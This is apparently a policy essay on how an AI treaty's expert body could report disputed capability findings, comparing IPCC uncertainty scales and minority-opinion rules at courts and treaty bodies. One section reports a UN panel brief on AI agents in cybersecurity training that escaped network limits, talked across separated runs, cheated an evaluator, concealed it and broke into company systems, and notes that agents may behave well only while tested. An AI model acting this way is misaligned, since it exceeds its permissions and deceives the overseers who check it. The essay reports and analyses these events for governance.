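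In May 2025, while governments were still negotiating the panel's form, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) offered a more detailed model in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, meant to balance scientific rigour with political legitimacy. The proposal's text, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), provides for notes of dissenting opinions. An Advisory Council could amend the report if two-thirds of its members approved each change. The council would aim to approve the final report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough. The proposal defends this departure from the IPCC's practice because an AI panel would cover a broader range of issues than any traditional scientific panel, and notes that the UN General Assembly decides its most important questions by the same majority.

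The two votes would work differently in a dispute over whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Suppose the council had 40 members, like the panel that governments eventually created, and the draft report included a finding that the model had crossed it. Opponents would need 27 votes to remove that finding, so a minority could not rewrite it. But 14 votes would be enough to block the whole report, and opponents who had lost the amendment vote could threaten to do that. A treaty body could remove that threat by publishing its finding whatever the result, with the number of votes for and against.

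The EU has gone further towards fixed rules for the scientific panel it set up under its AI Act. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the members to adopt rules of procedure by simple majority, in agreement with the secretariat, and to review them at least every two years. The rules must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This is quick, but an expert body that used it to decide whether a capability threshold had been met could not tell members who supported the finding from members who had not read the draft.

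### Disagreement over a real incident

The UN panel's work has since moved closer to the kind of question a treaty body would face. On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

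The panel separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It declines to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and says in its press release that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the panel's statement that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others dismiss both as highly unlikely. The panel adds that no reliable estimate exists.

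This passage reports disagreement more clearly than the July disclaimer because it ties the disagreement to a particular claim. It still leaves out the reasons for each view and does not indicate whether the panel's own members are divided in the same way. The experts may also have had probabilities in mind, even without a reliable estimate. A range from, say, 0.1% to 20% would be a poor forecast, but it would show governments how far apart the experts were.

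The panel also issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to list earlier versions beside any later ones. A treaty body could usefully do the same, so that if a finding changed from "crossed" to "probably crossed" after governments had seen it, anyone could see the change and ask why.

In October the three Umeå researchers published a different reading of the incident. They argue that OpenAI made harmful shortcuts the logical choice for the agents by giving them a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing the rules weakly. They say that the brief treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery about AI, and that legal liability would be a better response than more research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

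The two sides are closer than this suggests. The panel's press release gives overlooked cybersecurity as the default interpretation, and the brief discusses liability, including the difficulties of proving causation and defining reasonable care. The two sides still disagree about whether training also gave the agents goals that would cause trouble in a better set-up. Evaluators could investigate this by giving the same agents a task they can complete by permitted means, with firmly enforced rules. If the agents still broke out, poor security could not be the whole explanation. If they kept to the rules, the critics' account would look much stronger, although agents that recognised the test might behave well only while it lasted.

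Part of the argument is about what the agents' written reasoning proves. The panel explains that it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel departs from this usage, for example when it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group. They regard the agents' written reasoning as merely a plausible continuation of what the agents had seen. A capability finding rarely depends on motive, so an expert body can record that an agent entered another company's system and leave any disagreement about why to a separate part of the report.

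### Who can contradict a developer?

Most findings on individual models come from the companies that built them. According to the UN panel's July report, leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, but those thresholds have no standard evaluation or outside verification. Some laws require disclosures, but otherwise government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. An outside reviewer can therefore question a company's interpretation much more easily than its facts, and can question neither if the company publishes only its conclusion.

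METR published all three of its readings of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its conclusion about the threshold was compatible with OpenAI's. A harder case would be an evaluator concluding that a model had crossed the threshold when its developer said it had not. If the developer had to approve the evaluator's text first, as OpenAI did with METR's, governments might never learn of the disagreement.

International panels have the same weakness when they rely on developers' evidence. In a passage on the cyber abilities of recent models, including Anthropic's Mythos, the UN panel reports that the models found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. It also reports a success rate of 83.1% on a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier, but does not say in the passage who ran the benchmark. Tucker and colleagues objected more generally in July that the panel warns that developers assess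 their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. Labelling each figure "company result" or "independently repeated" would be a simple remedy.

With better access, outside experts could dispute a developer's results as well as their interpretation. The panel gives the example of a classifier trained on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a tool on a closed model only if the developer lets a trusted evaluator inspect that activity. Without this access, an expert who doubts the developer's result cannot show that it is wrong, and could write in a dissent only that the evidence is missing.

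## How does the IPCC express uncertainty, and would its scales suit a threshold finding?

Critics asked the UN's AI panel for calibrated language, which the IPCC has used for more than two decades. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules. IPCC authors express uncertainty on two scales, one for confidence in a finding and one for the likelihood of an outcome.

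The IPCC wanted common rules because its working groups had expressed uncertainty in different ways. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) reports that in the 2007 assessment, the group on physical science mostly used likelihood, while the group on the effects of climate change used both likelihood and confidence. A minister who read both volumes therefore had to learn two sets of terms.

### From evidence to a word

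Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is robust when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. Authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high. What they may report depends on both ratings, as the grid shows. Confidence rises towards the top right corner.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
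|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |
| Low agreement | The two ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |

The five confidence levels are very low, low, medium, high and very high. The note does not tie each cell to one level, so two careful teams with the same ratings could choose different levels. It also has no specific rule for three of the nine cells, including the middle one. An expert body judging a single AI model would often be in that middle cell, with moderate evidence and members who partly agree.

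If statistics, models or a survey of experts can support a probability, the authors may also give a likelihood, using these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
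| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Every "very likely" outcome is therefore also "likely". The note describes the boundaries as fuzzy, so 65% and 67% need not get different words.

IPCC authors should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may then omit the confidence level. They should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If a quantity is ambiguous or hard to measure, they should rate only the evidence and the agreement, and explain what the answer depends on. METR's three conflicting readings of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fall under this last rule.

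When authors know enough to give a probability range, such as 90–95%, or a full probability distribution, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they do so without using the terms in the note's table.

### What "low agreement" leaves out

A government that reads "low agreement" learns that experts differ, but not who holds which view, how many hold it, or why. The same label could describe a field split evenly over one assumption and a field with five incompatible theories.

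The reasons for a label are supposed to appear in the chapter, where authors write a "traceable account" of the evidence, agreement and any assumptions behind each main finding. Someone who reads the chapter may learn what the dispute is about, but most ministers will read only the summary, which gives the label without the account.

Authors tend to drop even the agreement label when they convert their ratings into a confidence level. Limited evidence with high agreement can become "medium confidence", and so can medium evidence with medium agreement. A government that reads "medium confidence" therefore cannot tell whether the experts agree but need more data or partly disagree, which is the main thing it needs to know when the verdict is split.

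### A disputed two metres

In its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), the IPCC found a better way to present a deep split on the subject that had caused trouble in 2007. Scientists still disagreed about how fast the ice sheets could break up. Some modellers expected that once Antarctica's floating ice shelves had gone, the tall cliffs behind them would collapse under their own weight. Others doubted that this would happen quickly, or at all.

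The IPCC left disputed ice-sheet processes out of its main range for sea-level rise and reported a separate figure that included them. Under very high emissions, it projected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, with medium confidence. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". It assigned low confidence to this second projection, which drew partly on probabilities elicited from ice-sheet specialists. The summary's graph shows it as a dashed line, separate from the shaded likely range.

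A coastal planner reading the 2007 report would have found a narrow range in the table and a warning in the text, whereas the 2021 report gave both numbers in the same place. The 2021 presentation also fits the 2010 note, under which authors should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern and explain why.

The planner still would not know how probable 2 metres is. By definition, a "likely" range may leave up to a third of the probability outside it, and the summary does not give the share near 2 metres. "Cannot be ruled out" has the same weakness here as in the companies' statements about biological weapons. The planner also would not learn from the summary which scientists take ice-cliff collapse seriously or what observation would change their minds.

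An AI expert body could copy the layout by finding, with medium confidence, that a model has not crossed the threshold with the tools available to evaluators, and then stating, with low confidence, what the model might do with better tools. It should attach a rough probability range to the second statement, even a very wide one, because a government may have to act on it long before the experts agree.

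### How consistently do authors use the scales?

Scott Janzwood, who studies how institutions handle uncertainty, counted every calibrated term in the three special reports that the IPCC published in 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. His 2020 study, *Confident, likely, or both?*, covers the chapters, their executive summaries and the summaries for policymakers. He also interviewed 14 people, both lead authors and the officials who train and support them.

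Confidence ratings made up 79% of the calibrated language in the policymakers' summary on 1.5°C, 94% in the one on land and almost 99% in the one on oceans and ice. Ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summaries, and the summary on 1.5°C had none, so the part of the report that ministers read gave the least information about disagreement. Findings of low certainty were also rarer in the summaries than in the chapters.

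Habit seems to explain some of the choices between confidence and likelihood terms. In the 1.5°C report, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms and had 42% of the report's authors from the physical science group. Part of this is reasonable, since physical scientists more often work with models that produce probabilities. But the difference between "high confidence" in one chapter and "very likely" in another may reflect professional custom rather than a different degree of doubt.

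More seriously, the interviews showed that authors disagreed about what the scales measure. One treated "very confident" and "very likely" as much the same, using the first for qualitative evidence and the second for numbers. Most saw likelihood as the output of a particular model or study, and confidence as their own judgement of whether to believe it. Authors who took the second view could report that an outcome is very likely in a model they do not much trust.

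This ambiguity would be worse in AI testing, because tests produce success rates. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 92% of attempts on a practice system. Most of Janzwood's authors might call success "very likely", meaning it happened in over 90% of attempts. A minister could easily read that as a 90% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, which is a separate claim about the world outside the test.

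Janzwood's interviewees blamed the inconsistent use of calibrated terms mainly on lack of time. Some teams added the terms only at the end, after they had written the text. One team working on glaciers lowered its confidence in its projections to "medium confidence" because the underlying models were fairly simple, but admitted that it had not done this consistently. Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on a physical science report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the authors who use likelihood terms most.

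*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022), a later survey of experts who had written for the IPCC, covered more of the disciplines. The physical scientists knew the guidance better than the others and followed it more often. The experts' judgements of confidence depended more on the strength of the evidence than on the degree of agreement. If members of an AI expert body behaved similarly, a finding could be labelled "high confidence" even though a sizeable minority rejected it, provided the majority thought the tests were good.

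The experts also gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it appeared beside "medium confidence" than when it appeared beside "high confidence". The guidance gives each term the same range whatever the confidence level. So even people who write these reports let the confidence level affect how they interpret likelihood terms. A treaty body could still use the IPCC's scales, but it could not expect its members to apply them in the same way just by adopting the definitions. It would have to train them on practice cases, as several of Janzwood's interviewees wanted the IPCC to do.

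### The Seventh Assessment still uses the 2010 rules

No revised guidance is known for the Seventh Assessment Report, which the IPCC is now writing. *Background material* (IPCC, 2026), prepared for the IPCC's February 2026 workshop on methods of assessment, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. Members of the workshop's steering committee wrote the paper and the IPCC has not endorsed it, but it is good evidence of current practice. The physical science group's first full draft went out for expert review from August to October, according to an IPCC release (2026), so any new guidance would now reach that group's authors late.

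Uncertainty language has not been a priority for the IPCC. The experts who planned the Seventh Assessment discussed twelve topics that cut across its volumes, including tipping points and approaches to risk, but uncertainty language is not on the list in an IPCC planning document (2025). Governments are also overdue to review the IPCC's wider principles and procedures. In March 2026 they postponed that review to later sessions, according to the IPCC.

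In a University of East Anglia report, participants in a 2023 workshop suggested rewriting the uncertainty rules so that they work across disciplines. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, object that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement rather than a process others could repeat. They would base these statements on systematic reviews, which gather and grade all the studies on a question by a fixed method. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, is a co-author.

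Systematic reviews would only partly help an AI expert body. A review might show how well practice hacking exercises predict real attacks in general, because researchers could publish many studies on that question. But it could not cover a model that a developer finished last month and only two teams have tested.

The IPCC left its uncertainty rules unchanged before the Sixth Assessment so that readers could compare that report with the Fifth. A treaty body would have the same reason to keep its scales fixed, since governments would want to compare the finding on this year's AI model with last year's. It would therefore do well to test the scales on older models before issuing its first formal finding.

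### What happens when governments approve each line

Representatives of 195 governments, rather than the experts, give final approval to an IPCC summary. After commenting on earlier drafts, they meet to go through it line by line. They accept or reject the full underlying report as a whole. The authors are there to check that changes to the summary remain consistent with the report's chapters, and they sometimes adjust the chapters slightly afterwards, which the IPCC calls "trickle-back". The governments try to decide by consensus and nearly always succeed.

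In return, once governments have adopted a report, they all recognise its findings as a factual basis, according to cash.ch's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*. This would help an AI treaty a great deal, because a state that had approved a finding of "crossed" could hardly dispute it when the duties began.

Approval can also change how a summary presents doubt, partly before the meeting starts. One of Janzwood's interviewees expected governments to object to low-confidence statements and ask to hear only what scientists know. Authors who expect that reaction will leave such statements out. Others said they leave them out because space in the summary is limited and they prefer to use it for firm findings. The interviews cannot separate the two motives. The interviewed authors also said that approval meetings rarely dwell on particular uncertainty terms, such as "likely" and "very likely".

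Governments approved the 2-metre sea-level projection with "low confidence" attached, so they will accept such a statement at least sometimes. Janzwood's interviewees said that authors have to defend these findings vigorously. That may work for a famous problem like Antarctic ice, but people might not defend a doubtful result about one AI model as hard.

Negotiators can also make a claim vaguer instead of changing the uncertainty term attached to it. "The model can break into hospital networks" might earn medium confidence, while "the model has advanced cyber capabilities" would earn high confidence but give a government almost no information. The 2010 note warns authors against findings so general that they lose their meaning. Governments have made IPCC text vaguer, though the documented case concerns outlines, not findings. *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action*, an opinion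 piece on the news site Science|Business, describes how a long heading on moving from fossil fuels to electricity and clean energy became "Energy transitions". It is harder to say how often this happens to uncertain findings.

Delay may be the larger danger for AI. By October 2026, governments had spent nearly three years failing to agree on when the Seventh Assessment should appear, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China asked for more time, arguing that scientists from poorer countries needed it to take part. According to cash.ch, Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China were trying to hold the reports back because these countries produce fossil fuels. Each explanation may be true of some states. Under an AI treaty, a state that wanted to protect a developer could ask for more time on equally respectable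 grounds, and the developer's model might be in wide use before the other states responded.

A treaty could keep some of the benefit by letting governments approve the general method in advance and leaving individual findings to the experts. If governments also insisted on approving each finding, the expert body should publish its own wording first, so that readers could compare it with the approved version.

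### One AI finding, written three ways

In an invented example of how the scales would work, the threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Evaluators run a model 60 times against three practice networks, and it succeeds 21 times. All seven members of the expert body accept these results. Five think the practice networks resemble real ones and put the probability that the model has crossed the threshold at 80%, 80%, 85%, 85% and 90%. The other two think real defenders would have noticed the intrusions, and put it at 50% and 40%. The average of the seven estimates is 73%.

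The body rates both the evidence and the agreement as medium. It could then write any of the following:

| Version | Finding |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | The model can break into a well-defended company network without human help (medium confidence). |
| Likelihood only | It is likely that the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. |
| Both | It is likely that the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help (medium confidence). |

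Recent IPCC practice would favour the first version, which is the least useful for a decision. A state whose cut-off for action is 70% needs to know whether the probability is above or below that figure, which a confidence level does not show. The state also cannot see that the evidence is moderate and that two members disagree with the rest.

The second version gives the state a probability of at least 66%. A government with a cut-off of 60% can act on that, but one with a cut-off of 80% can't tell whether it has been met, because "likely" covers both 73% and 95%. The wording also overstates how much the body knows. Under the IPCC's rules, a likelihood without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence, which three practice networks do not support.

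The third is the most informative. Strictly, the body should not give a likelihood when it has only medium confidence, though the IPCC's own sea-level range in 2021 combined "likely" with "medium confidence". One IPCC author interviewed by Janzwood thought that using two scales in one sentence would mostly confuse people. The bigger flaw for a split verdict is that the dissent is missing. Two of the seven members doubt that the model could get past real defenders, and a government that knew this could order a test with a live security team watching the network.

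Readers could also confuse two different probabilities expressed on the IPCC's scale. The model succeeded in 35% of its runs, which is "about as likely as not" on that scale. An evaluator could correctly use that phrase for the chance that one attempt succeeds, while the expert body correctly used "likely" for the chance that the model has the ability. The report would have to specify each time which probability the term describes.

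### Would the scales fit?

The IPCC built its scales to summarise large bodies of research. Its authors assess published work and do no research of their own, and a full report takes three or four years, with several rounds of review. An expert body under an AI treaty might have a few test results, some of them from the developer, and a deadline of weeks. IPCC authors in Janzwood's study of special reports blamed haste for careless wording, even though they had far more than a few weeks.

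"Agreement" would also need a new meaning. The IPCC uses it mainly to describe how far published studies agree. A new AI model has hardly any published studies, so the body would have to rate agreement between its tests or between its members. In the invented case, the test results are very clear, but the members still disagree about what they imply. A body that didn't define the word might report "high agreement" because its test scores matched, even though its members were split.

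"Likely" causes trouble when a finding depends on several steps. Suppose that the model has crossed the threshold only if its skills carry over to real networks and it can also avoid detection there. If the first is likely, and the second is likely given the first, the probability of both could be as low as

0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 0.44.

Two steps that are each "likely" can therefore produce a conclusion that is only "about as likely as not", and with a third step the minimum probability falls to 29%. The 2010 note partly addresses this problem by asking authors to judge a cause separately from the effect that depends on it. An AI expert body should give a number for every step so that the probabilities can be multiplied.

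The IPCC's low-probability categories are too wide for the worst dangers. A government might want to act if there is at least a 5% chance that a model could help someone make a pandemic virus. "Unlikely" covers everything from zero to 33%, and even "very unlikely" covers both 2% and 9%, which fall on opposite sides of that government's cut-off. The narrower terms help a little, but few expert bodies could tell 1% from 5% on the evidence of a handful of tests. A range such as "2% to 15%" would show the government that its cut-off lies within what the experts consider possible.

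The fuzzy boundaries would cause a different problem if the treaty made "likely" a trigger for duties. The IPCC can tolerate them because little depends on whether the probability of a climate outcome is 65% or 67%. Under the treaty, a company's training run could depend on that difference, and members would know this when they moved their estimate by two points.

Other scientists have simplified the IPCC's scheme for narrower uses. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for an international assessment of ozone in the lower atmosphere, uses fewer likelihood levels and applies them only to the reliability of a trend. Analysts can choose the word for each level using a statistic, such as the size of a trend compared with the noise around it. AI evaluators can do the same for a success rate in a test. But most of the argument will be about whether success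 in the test means danger outside it, and evaluators have no comparable formula for that.

The 2010 note's advice on how groups should form and report judgments is more worth copying than its scales. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to settle on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that members each write down an estimate before the discussion begins. They tell authors to decide early which questions need a collective answer and which need a description of several views, and to agree on a fair procedure before disputes arise. They also recommend stating a probability both ways. For example, readers would see both a 73% chance that the model has crossed the threshold and a 27% chance that it has not. An expert body could do all of this within a few weeks, and would then have little reason to replace its seven written estimates and the reasons for them with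 the word "likely".

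## How do courts and treaty bodies publish minority views?

The IPCC's scales leave out who disagrees and why. Courts and several treaty bodies publish that information as minority views. Some name the dissenters, while others forbid naming them. In most of these bodies, minority views don't change the majority's result, but in at least one treaty committee a large enough minority can block a recommendation.

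### Five sets of rules

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, gives dissenters the most freedom. Article 57 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945) entitles any judge to deliver a separate opinion when the judgment is not fully unanimous. Jhabvala notes that, despite some scholars' early misgivings, this right has consistently been interpreted to cover both individual and joint dissents. Judges sign their opinions, but the Court's rules also let them record a dissent without reasons in a short declaration. An expert body should require dissenters to give reasons, since a government learns little more from an unexplained dissent than from the vote count.

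The World Trade Organization (WTO) allows adjudicators to dissent but does not name those who do. A panel, usually of three people, hears a trade dispute first. The losing side could then appeal to the seven-member Appellate Body until 2019, when the body stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments. Article 14.3 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* makes the opinions of individual panelists anonymous, and Article 17.11 does the same for the Appellate Body. Pauwelyn and Pelc, in *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, call the WTO the only major international tribunal that allows dissent but keeps it anonymous.

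The other three bodies give scientific or technical advice, so they are closer to what an AI treaty would need. Under the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, a review committee of government-designated experts advises on which chemicals to control. Article 19 requires the committee to make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, the committee can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The convention itself does not give outvoted members the right to attach a written dissent.

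The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a technical panel that advises on substitutes for the chemicals the treaty controls. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* require reports to come from a consensus process and to "reflect any minority views appropriately". "Appropriately" could mean a full chapter or a footnote saying that one member disagreed. According to UNEP's *TEAP Primer*, the panel added detail by setting out its own procedures on consensus in a report of May 2013.

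The same terms of reference protect disagreement between groups of experts. When one of the panel's specialist committees finishes a report, the panel may add comments and, with the committee's agreement, correct facts and wording, but it must otherwise pass the report to governments unchanged. An AI expert body with separate committees for cyber and biological risk could adopt this rule so that a committee's warning would reach governments even if the main body objected to it.

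The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, has the most useful rule for an AI finding. Its working groups judge how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer. When members interpret the evidence in significantly different ways, the agency's Preamble, which governs its evaluations, calls for a brief summary of the alternative interpretations, the scientific rationale for each and an indication of how much support each had. In 2011 a working group classified the radio waves from mobile phones as possibly carcinogenic, but a few members considered the human evidence inadequate. Their reasons, which a reader could check without knowing who had given them, were that the main studies were inconsistent, a large Danish study had found no increase in brain tumours, and tumour rates had not risen along with phone use.

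| Body | Who may dissent | By name? | Are reasons required? | Can dissent change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Any judge | Yes | No | No, the majority's judgment binds the parties |
| WTO panel | Any panelist | No | The anonymity rule does not ask for them | No, the majority's findings stand |
| Stockholm review committee | Any member may vote against | The convention does not say | No | Yes, if more than a third of those voting are opposed |
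| Montreal Protocol technical panel | Any minority | The terms do not say | The terms do not say | No, it only advises |
| International Agency for Research on Cancer | Members with a significantly different interpretation | No | Yes | No, the group's evaluation stands |

A dissent that cannot change a result can still affect later decisions. In the WTO dispute over hormone-treated beef, for example, the Appellate Body accepted that a government may act on a minority opinion held by respected scientists.

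Under the Stockholm rule, abstentions make a recommendation easier to pass because abstainers normally do not count as "voting". If all 31 committee members vote, a recommendation needs 21 votes in favour, and 11 opponents can block it. If six members abstain, it needs only 17 votes, and blocking it takes nine. An expert who has doubts but abstains to avoid openly opposing the majority therefore helps the recommendation pass. A treaty that used this rule for AI should require abstentions to be published separately, because six abstentions on a capability finding would show governments that many of the experts were unsure.

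### The endosulfan vote

Endosulfan is an insecticide that farmers used on cotton, coffee, tea and other crops. The European Community proposed it for control under the Stockholm Convention in 2007. India, a major producer and user, opposed this. The committee had to decide whether endosulfan met the treaty's screening criteria, such as lasting a long time in the environment and building up in living things. It then had to decide whether its long-distance spread was likely to cause enough harm to warrant global action.

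The dispute was partly about what to measure. Endosulfan can break down fairly quickly, but one of its breakdown products, endosulfan sulfate, is also toxic and lasts longer. An assessor who counts both will find a more persistent pollutant than one who counts only the original chemical. Opponents also argued that traces in remote places such as the Arctic showed that endosulfan travelled, but not that it did harm there. Governments could not tell from a vote whether the committee had divided over how to define the pollutant or over what to infer from the traces.

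The committee failed to reach consensus and voted at more than one stage. In October 2010 it recommended, with the two-thirds majority it needed, that governments list endosulfan for elimination, with some exemptions. India's member objected to the evidence and to the voting, arguing that the committee should have kept looking for consensus.

The parties then had to decide, and the convention required them to take account of scientific uncertainty. Under the rules on the Stockholm Convention's *Amendments* page, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment if consensus fails, so they could have outvoted India. They negotiated instead, and in April 2011 they agreed by consensus to eliminate endosulfan, with temporary exemptions for specified combinations of crops and pests. India joined the consensus after securing the exemptions and the prospect of financial help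 with alternatives. The decision, SC-5/3, appears among the amendments to Annex A in the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (2019).

The bargain gave India more time without requiring the experts to weaken their finding. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise leave a finding of "crossed" as the experts wrote it and negotiate how quickly a developer must comply. The comparison has limits, because endosulfan had been on the market for about half a century and had a large scientific literature. The endosulfan decision also came almost four years after the proposal, which would be far too slow for AI.

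### Whaling science in court

The International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s, but the whaling convention still lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan used this provision for JARPA II, an Antarctic research programme that began in 2005. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year.

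The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee reviews research whaling programmes but cannot approve or forbid them. Governments nominate many of its members. Its reports on Japan's research set out opposing views side by side, typically attributing one to "some members" and the other to those who disagreed. In 2005, dozens of members refused to take part in the review of Japan's JARPA II programme because the committee had not finished assessing 18 years of results from the previous one. They submitted their own critique of the programme, which other scientists defended. Governments received two incompatible assessments and no joint finding on whether the research justified killing the whales.

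In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a case Australia brought against Japan in 2010, the ICJ ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan had not issued the JARPA II permits for purposes of scientific research. The judges did not decide which group of scientists was right. They accepted that the programme could broadly be called scientific research, then asked whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

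They could answer that question largely from facts that neither side disputed. Japan had caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in the first seven seasons, yet had not revised the programme's aims. It could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, neither related to those aims. Even the expert Japan called conceded that its scientists had not always clearly explained how they chose the sample sizes.

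The Scientific Committee's record was most useful for its dates and its requests. It showed that Japan had launched JARPA II before the final review of the earlier programme. The Court thought this supported the view that factors other than science had helped determine the sample sizes and the launch date. It also held that Japan should have given due regard to recommendations to assess whether non-lethal methods would work, because members of the Commission have a duty to cooperate with it and its Scientific Committee. But the Court refused to treat the Commission's resolutions on research whaling as an agreed interpretation of the treaty, because many had passed without the support of all members, and in particular without Japan's.

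The judges disagreed too, and published their reasons under their names. Judge Owada of Japan, one of the four dissenters, argued that assessing the programme's scientific merits was a job for the Scientific Committee. Hilary Charlesworth, whom Australia had chosen to sit in the case, voted with the majority. Readers can see that each vote matched the interests of the state linked to the judge, though this does not prove that either judge voted for that reason.

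This suggests that an AI expert body should record what both sides accept as well as what they dispute. If its members disagree about whether a model is dangerous but all agree that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run, governments could act on the skipped test without settling the scientific argument. However, they should not rely on a court to sort out the record afterwards, because a judgment can come late. Japan had run JARPA II for more than eight years before the court ruled.

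### How often do WTO adjudicators dissent?

WTO panels and the Appellate Body have very rarely published minority views. Lewis (2006), in *The Lack of Dissent in WTO Dispute Settlement*, found separate opinions of any kind in fewer than 5% of panel reports and 2% of Appellate Body reports. They became somewhat more common afterwards. Kim and Mavroidis (2018), in *Dissenting opinions in the WTO appellate body*, counted eight in over 140 Appellate Body reports and considered only four to be genuine dissents. *Can Judicial Norms Protect Against Political Pressure?* (2021) counts nine separate opinions in 123 Appellate Body rulings over 25 years, or 7.3%. The percentages differ partly because the researchers covered different periods and counted related reports differently. Pauwelyn and Pelc put the rate of dissent in panel reports only slightly above the Appellate Body's.

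Explanations for the WTO's habit of unanimous rulings mostly concern incentives. Kim and Mavroidis trace the habit to the WTO's predecessor, which preferred unanimous rulings, hoping they would strengthen its legitimacy. Lewis argues that the WTO actively discourages dissent. *Can Judicial Norms Protect Against Political Pressure?* reports that the first chair of the Appellate Body wanted to avoid minority opinions "at all costs", and explains this as self-protection. Members served four years and could be reappointed only if no government objected, and a unanimous ruling made it harder to blame any one of them. A member whose government had wanted a dissent could also tell it that they had lost the argument and that members never dissented.

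That excuse stopped working after the first true dissent in 2005. Governments could now expect their own nationals to dissent, the study argues, and the United States began blocking the reappointment of its own Appellate Body members. The timing is consistent with this argument, but other disputes over the Appellate Body's rulings were also growing then, so it is hard to tell how much the change in practice contributed to the blocking.

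Panelists have less reason to worry about reappointment because they serve on one case at a time, so another explanation may apply to them. Pauwelyn and Pelc compared the style of panel reports with articles that panelists and WTO staff had published elsewhere. Of 69 results clear enough to identify a likely author, 62 pointed to staff. If staff do most of the drafting, a panelist who disagrees may have to write a dissent with little help and respond to a text by people who know the law better. This explanation is inferred from who appears to write the reports, but an AI expert body could easily reduce the problem by giving the minority its own drafting support.

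Whatever the cause, the small number of dissents does not mean that the adjudicators usually agreed. The published dissents were not obviously weak, either. Lewis found that the Appellate Body adopted, in whole or in part, 60% of the arguments raised in panel dissents. There had been very few panel dissents by then, so one or two more cases could have changed the percentage a lot.

### Named or anonymous?

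The best evidence on nationality comes from the Appellate Body, which chose three of its seven members for each appeal effectively at random and did not exclude nationals of the countries in the dispute. Researchers could therefore compare similar cases with and without a national of the defending country. *Can Judicial Norms Protect Against Political Pressure?* found no consistent national bias in the rulings as a whole. But when one of the three members came from the defending country, the odds of a separate opinion were about five or six times as high, and those of a true dissent at least ten times as high.

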